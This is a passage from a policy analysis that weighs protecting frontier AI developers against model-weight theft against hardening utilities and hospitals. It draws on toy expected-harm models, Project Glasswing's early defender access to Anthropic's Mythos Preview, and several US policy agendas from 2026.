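Almost none of the harm in the table required a frontier AI model. The attackers relied on default passwords, missing login checks and unpatched software, which would all exist even if nobody ever stole a model. The Monterrey attacker had paid services from Anthropic and OpenAI and did not need stolen weights. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that many of the most urgent fixes "have nothing to do with AI". They call investment in defence the only long-term solution, but they are comparing it with restrictions on access to models and do not discuss the developers' own security.

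A frontier model would help most with the kinds of attack that have not happened yet. A disaster on the scale of the Lloyd's scenario requires knowledge of many kinds of equipment, stealth at dozens of sites and enough skilled labour to attack them all at once. A capable model could help with all three. The most capable states already have much of the knowledge, so the main benefit to them would be scale. A criminal or terrorist group would gain more because it lacks specialists, but it might not need to steal a model. Mythos Preview succeeded on Cooling Tower in May 2026. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, as Lee and Barry estimate, one could match that result around the end of 2026.

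So the ranking depends heavily on how much a stolen model would raise the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose that familiar kinds of attack kill ten people a year, and that attackers' existing tools create a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that kills 3,000. Without any theft, that is 40 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that attackers have a stolen frontier model, which would raise the yearly chance of disaster to 3 per cent. The possibility of theft then adds 18 expected deaths a year, for a total of 58. Perfect security at AI developers would prevent those 18, while hardening that halved every risk to essential services would prevent 29.

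If the stolen model raised the chance of disaster to 10 per cent instead, perfect security at the developers would prevent 81 expected deaths and the hardening would prevent about 60. The two would prevent the same number if the stolen model raised the chance to about 5.4 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure. Perfect security and halving every risk are both optimistic assumptions, and preventing theft helps only until open-weight models catch up.

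A reasonable argument for securing developers first is that large, coordinated attacks are mostly beyond today's attackers and a stolen model would make them feasible. The tests give this argument some support, but the real attacks of 2026 have so far given it very little. For the more ordinary harm that hospitals already suffer, the evidence clearly favours hardening the hospitals and their suppliers.

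## Whether the two efforts compete for the same money, people and time

Many people who work on AI and cyberattacks would rather not choose between protecting AI developers and protecting essential services. They argue that each makes the other more useful. Better security at developers delays attackers from getting a dangerous capability, which lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer, and essential services can use the extra months to harden their systems.

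The 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) gives the fullest version of this argument. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and leads it by about eight months in model ability. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could add several months to that lead, and blocking distillation could add about seven more. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years. Protecting model weights would stop China from erasing the lead by stealing them, and the United States would use the time to build its defences.

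Delay and extra engineering teams each make the other more valuable. If each team hardens one utility or hospital a month, an extra month of delay lets 200 teams protect another 200 operators, but it lets 400 teams protect another 400.

### Testing the combined case

The toy model of theft and hardening is less encouraging. In its main case, with an open-weight lag of 8 months, stopping the theft saves 1.8*h* and finishing the hardening six months sooner saves 6*h*, where *h* is the harm services suffer in a month of exposure. Doing both saves 7.8*h*, which is just the sum, so neither effort makes the other more valuable.

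With a lag of 36 months, stopping the theft and hardening faster become substitutes. Stopping the theft alone saves 10.2*h*, hardening faster alone saves 1.8*h*, and doing both saves 10.2*h*. If nobody can steal the model, services finish hardening before attackers have it, so hardening faster saves nothing more.

The toy model and the example with the teams give different results because they use different measures of success. In the example, the aim is to have everyone ready in time, so an operator that finishes hardening a month late counts as a complete failure, while in the toy model it suffers one month of harm.

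The case for doing both is therefore strongest when attackers do most of their damage soon after they get a capability. Suppose they do all the damage they can within 12 months, and hardening finishes at month 20 rather than month 36. Services then suffer 12*h* with or without a theft, so stopping the theft saves nothing by itself. Finishing hardening six months sooner saves 4.2*h* by itself, and doing both saves 6*h*, so stopping the theft adds 1.8*h*, but only when hardening also finishes sooner. A power plant whose generators an attacker has already wrecked fits this pattern, while ransomware gangs that return every year fit the original toy model better.

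The measures aimed at developers and chips reinforce each other more reliably. If controls on chips and distillation stretched the lag from 8 months to 24, close to IFP's best case, stopping the theft would save 6.6*h* instead of 1.8*h*. That is slightly more than finishing the hardening six months sooner would save. A government that lengthens the lag therefore has much more reason to guard the weights. The longer lag would save 16*h* if nobody could steal the model, but only 11.2*h* with a 30 per cent chance of theft.

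### Who can pay

AI companies can afford most of the security that protects them from criminals, but they have too little reason to buy protection for everyone else. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $2 billion and other people $20 billion, and that a $500 million security programme would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The programme is worth $2.2 billion to society as a whole but only $200 million to the developer, which is less than it costs, so the developer will decline to pay for it unless the law requires it.

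Public money is easier to justify for facilities that no company would build alone. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof-of-concept secure data centre and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. These would run models rather than train them, and AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could donate the hardware. Both would cost far less than the tens of billions that Nevo expects for full-scale SL5 sites, so a government could start with them without committing to full-scale sites.

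Many utilities could not fund comparable work themselves. In October 2026 the consulting firm Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, put $10 million into free tools and training for up to 500 utilities. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the programme is open to utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue, a group that the three organisations say includes 97 per cent of American utilities.

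That is $20,000 per utility if all 500 places fill. At that rate, the cost of RAND's larger data centre would pay for help to roughly 14,000 to 17,000 utilities, and $1 billion would cover all of the country's community water systems, of which there are about 50,000. Replacing old control equipment would cost much more, but a utility could make a good start on passwords, monitoring and staff training with $20,000.

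Free help does not reach everyone who needs it. By September 2024, around 350 of some 1,800 small rural hospitals were using a free cybersecurity programme technology companies had announced in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House's free cyber* (2024). A hospital with one overworked IT manager may not have time to apply for help or to install what it receives.

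The government is now trying a more hands-on approach. Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that began in August 2026, offers Texas water utilities free AI tools, mock attacks and private-sector expertise (Abdullahi, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*, 2026). It could lead to a national programme, according to Sabin (*Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, 2026). In October the White House announced similar help for South Carolina's hospitals (DiMolfetta, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, 2026).

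Charities are filling some of the gap. More than 100 water systems, about 0.2 per cent of community water systems, contacted the new Water Watch Center between August and late November (Teale 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Another group, DEF CON Franklin, wants grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems, but its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). A philanthropic fund can clearly help these systems, whereas a leading AI company does not need a grant to improve its login system.

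Federal support has been shrinking. CISA, the agency that helps infrastructure operators with cybersecurity, went from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the agency's funding by $495 million, to about $2.4 billion. The 2025 budget request included about $13 billion for cybersecurity across civilian agencies, but most of that money protects the government's own systems.

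### People and attention

The two efforts draw on mostly separate sources of money, but they overlap more in the people they need. More than a million Americans work in cybersecurity, so a few hundred extra hires by AI companies would hardly affect the overall market. But far fewer people know how to keep out a determined state. AI companies can outbid almost any public employer for these specialists, and a law requiring stronger security would increase demand for them.

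Specialists in operational technology are scarce too, but developers compete for them less. An SL5 data centre mainly needs experts in chips, encryption and physical security, plus some people who can protect its power and cooling controls. A water utility needs someone who knows what happens when a pump stops. CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* reports one security company's view that operational technology needs its own experts because an incident can do physical damage. An experienced cloud security engineer cannot safely take over that work in a week.

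Both efforts could also use intelligence agencies' classified information about foreign hackers. IFP wants the FBI, NSA and CIA to help AI companies detect and mislead spies, and the NSA to invest in wider cyber defence, including systems that track AI-driven attacks across many networks. Some of this work is easy to share. One warning about a new attack method can go to thousands of utilities, while helping a developer catch a spy among its staff may occupy a team for months.

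Officials' time is probably the tightest constraint. IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) names CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in seven of its recommendations, including those on cyber defence and protecting weights. It recommends that Congress give the centre at least $84 million a year, and notes that IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lost more than five times that many people in 2025. If the same few officials have to write standards for data centres, test new models and coordinate repairs at utilities, some of the work will be delayed even with a generous budget.

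More hiring would ease the competition for people. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the June 2026 executive order announced plans to recruit more cybersecurity experts. But new recruits need time to learn the work, and the AI companies want many of the same people.

Compute can be scarce as well. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that officials gave limited compute as one important reason when the White House reportedly held up a wider release of Anthropic's Mythos model. A chip that is helping a hospital's supplier look for flaws can't also be used for training or for paying customers.

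### Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

Giving defenders a new model before anyone else gets it is the most direct way to connect the two efforts. The developer keeps the model away from attackers while defenders use it to find and fix flaws.

Project Glasswing is the main example. Anthropic gave 11 large partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to its launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).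 Credits help organisations that already have security engineers, but a small hospital cannot use them to hire one.

According to Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

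Fixing open-source software was much slower, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. Mythos rated 6,202 flaws there as serious, and human reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and agreed on 1,094. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of about 530 flaws, partly because the normal 90-day period for repairs was still running. But companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that the speed of repairs depends heavily on whether the person receiving a report has the time and authority to act on it.

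In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than the 20,000 a small water company might serve. Many of the new partners are vendors whose software other organisations rely on, so small utilities and hospitals were meant to benefit mainly through their suppliers.

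If a company that makes pump controllers for utilities uses Mythos to find a flaw and releases a fix, a utility with nobody to install it may even end up worse off, because attackers can use the new code to locate the flaw. Neither of Anthropic's two early updates includes figures for fixes installed at water companies or hospitals. The programme clearly improved widely used software, but there is little evidence that small operators became safer.

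Access also tends to go to organisations that know how to ask for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that companies spent two months lobbying Anthropic before the June expansion, and that OpenAI vets defenders in a similar way. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. This is fairer than lobbying, but of little use to a utility without a security team.

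### More access means more ways in

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. But it said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model with such capabilities to everyone. This makes it hard to decide how quickly to widen access.

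A partner with an account never holds the model's weights, so someone who takes over the account can use the model but cannot simply copy it. The contractors with an unauthorised key used the model this way in April. If each of 200 partners has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of its account in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent.

Wider access can also raise the risk to the weights. Partners can reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or through those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so more data centres probably have to process the weights.

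Anthropic sensibly requires partners to meet security standards before they get access, but this excludes some of the organisations that most need help. One solution is for a few specialist companies to use the model on behalf of many small operators. With 20 such companies instead of 200 account holders, and the same 1 per cent risk each, the chance of losing at least one account falls to about 18 per cent. Each account might be more valuable to an attacker, so the companies would need better protection than an ordinary customer.

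IFP suggests eventually using a secure data centre to run programmes that find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The strict limit on outgoing data would matter little for this work, because utilities' software could enter at full speed and only short reports and fixes would need to leave. Spending on SL5 would then directly support hardening instead of competing with it.

### How policy agendas divide the work

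ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. It argues that AI companies protect their own property against competitors, criminals and insiders, but lack the resources to resist states or coordinate across sectors. Designation would give AI a lead federal agency, require companies to report serious incidents and identify the most important firms for government help. ARI also wants security baselines for AI data centres and a task force to audit them.

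CISA judges a proposed critical infrastructure sector by whether it is cohesive, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules manage its risks poorly, and whether official coordination would help. In 2024 the government declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy, partly because other agencies already covered their risks. ARI thinks AI passes the test because no agency has comparable authority over model theft or tampering. Designating AI would cost little, but the lead agency and CISA would need people to do the work. Without more staff, attention to AI could come at the expense of the 16 existing sectors.

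IFP covers both efforts in more detail than ARI. It calls for guidelines for SL4 and SL5, and a government prototype of a secure cluster. For infrastructure, it proposes "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national programme that would give defenders AI tools and free compute. Hardening also takes three years in the toy model. But IFP expected Chinese organisations to have widely deployable models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, about four months after it made the estimate. Most of the repairs would therefore come after the capability had spread, and in that case, starting sooner prevents the most harm.

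CSIS concentrates on defenders. It expects power and water utilities to adopt better security slowly because they often lack money, urgency and expertise, and it wants Congress to pay for some of the work. Its other main concern is reviewing new models for dangerous abilities before and after release.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 also covered both model reviews and repairs. It told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing flaws. CSIS reports that the order also called for a 30-day review of new frontier models and told several agencies to develop classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The order was weaker than earlier plans, according to CyberScoop. Within two weeks, the administration had imposed its short-lived restrictions on Anthropic's models. It also held back an OpenAI model.

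The White House's accord with AI companies, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and deals more with the companies' conduct. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could push a company to protect its model weights better, if the standards cover this.

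| Agenda | Main measures for AI developers | Main measures for essential services |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Critical infrastructure status, security baselines, audits of data centres | Coordination between AI and existing sectors |
| IFP | SL4 and SL5 guidelines, a prototype secure cluster, help against spies | AI tools and compute for defenders, large-scale repair of software |
| CSIS | Reviews of new models | Funding, technical help, better reporting of breaches |
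| June 2026 executive order | 30-day reviews, classified tests of hacking ability | A clearinghouse for finding and fixing flaws |
| September 2026 accord | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | None among the reported deadlines |

None of these agendas specifies which effort should get priority when both need the same people. IFP comes closest to explaining how the two fit together, but it devotes seven recommendations to extending America's lead and two to resilience, one of which concerns biological threats. These counts are a poor measure of priority, since one large repair programme could cost more than several sets of guidelines. The number of engineers the government assigns to each effort would show its priorities more clearly, as would whether CISA gets enough of them to send some to the utilities that never apply for help.
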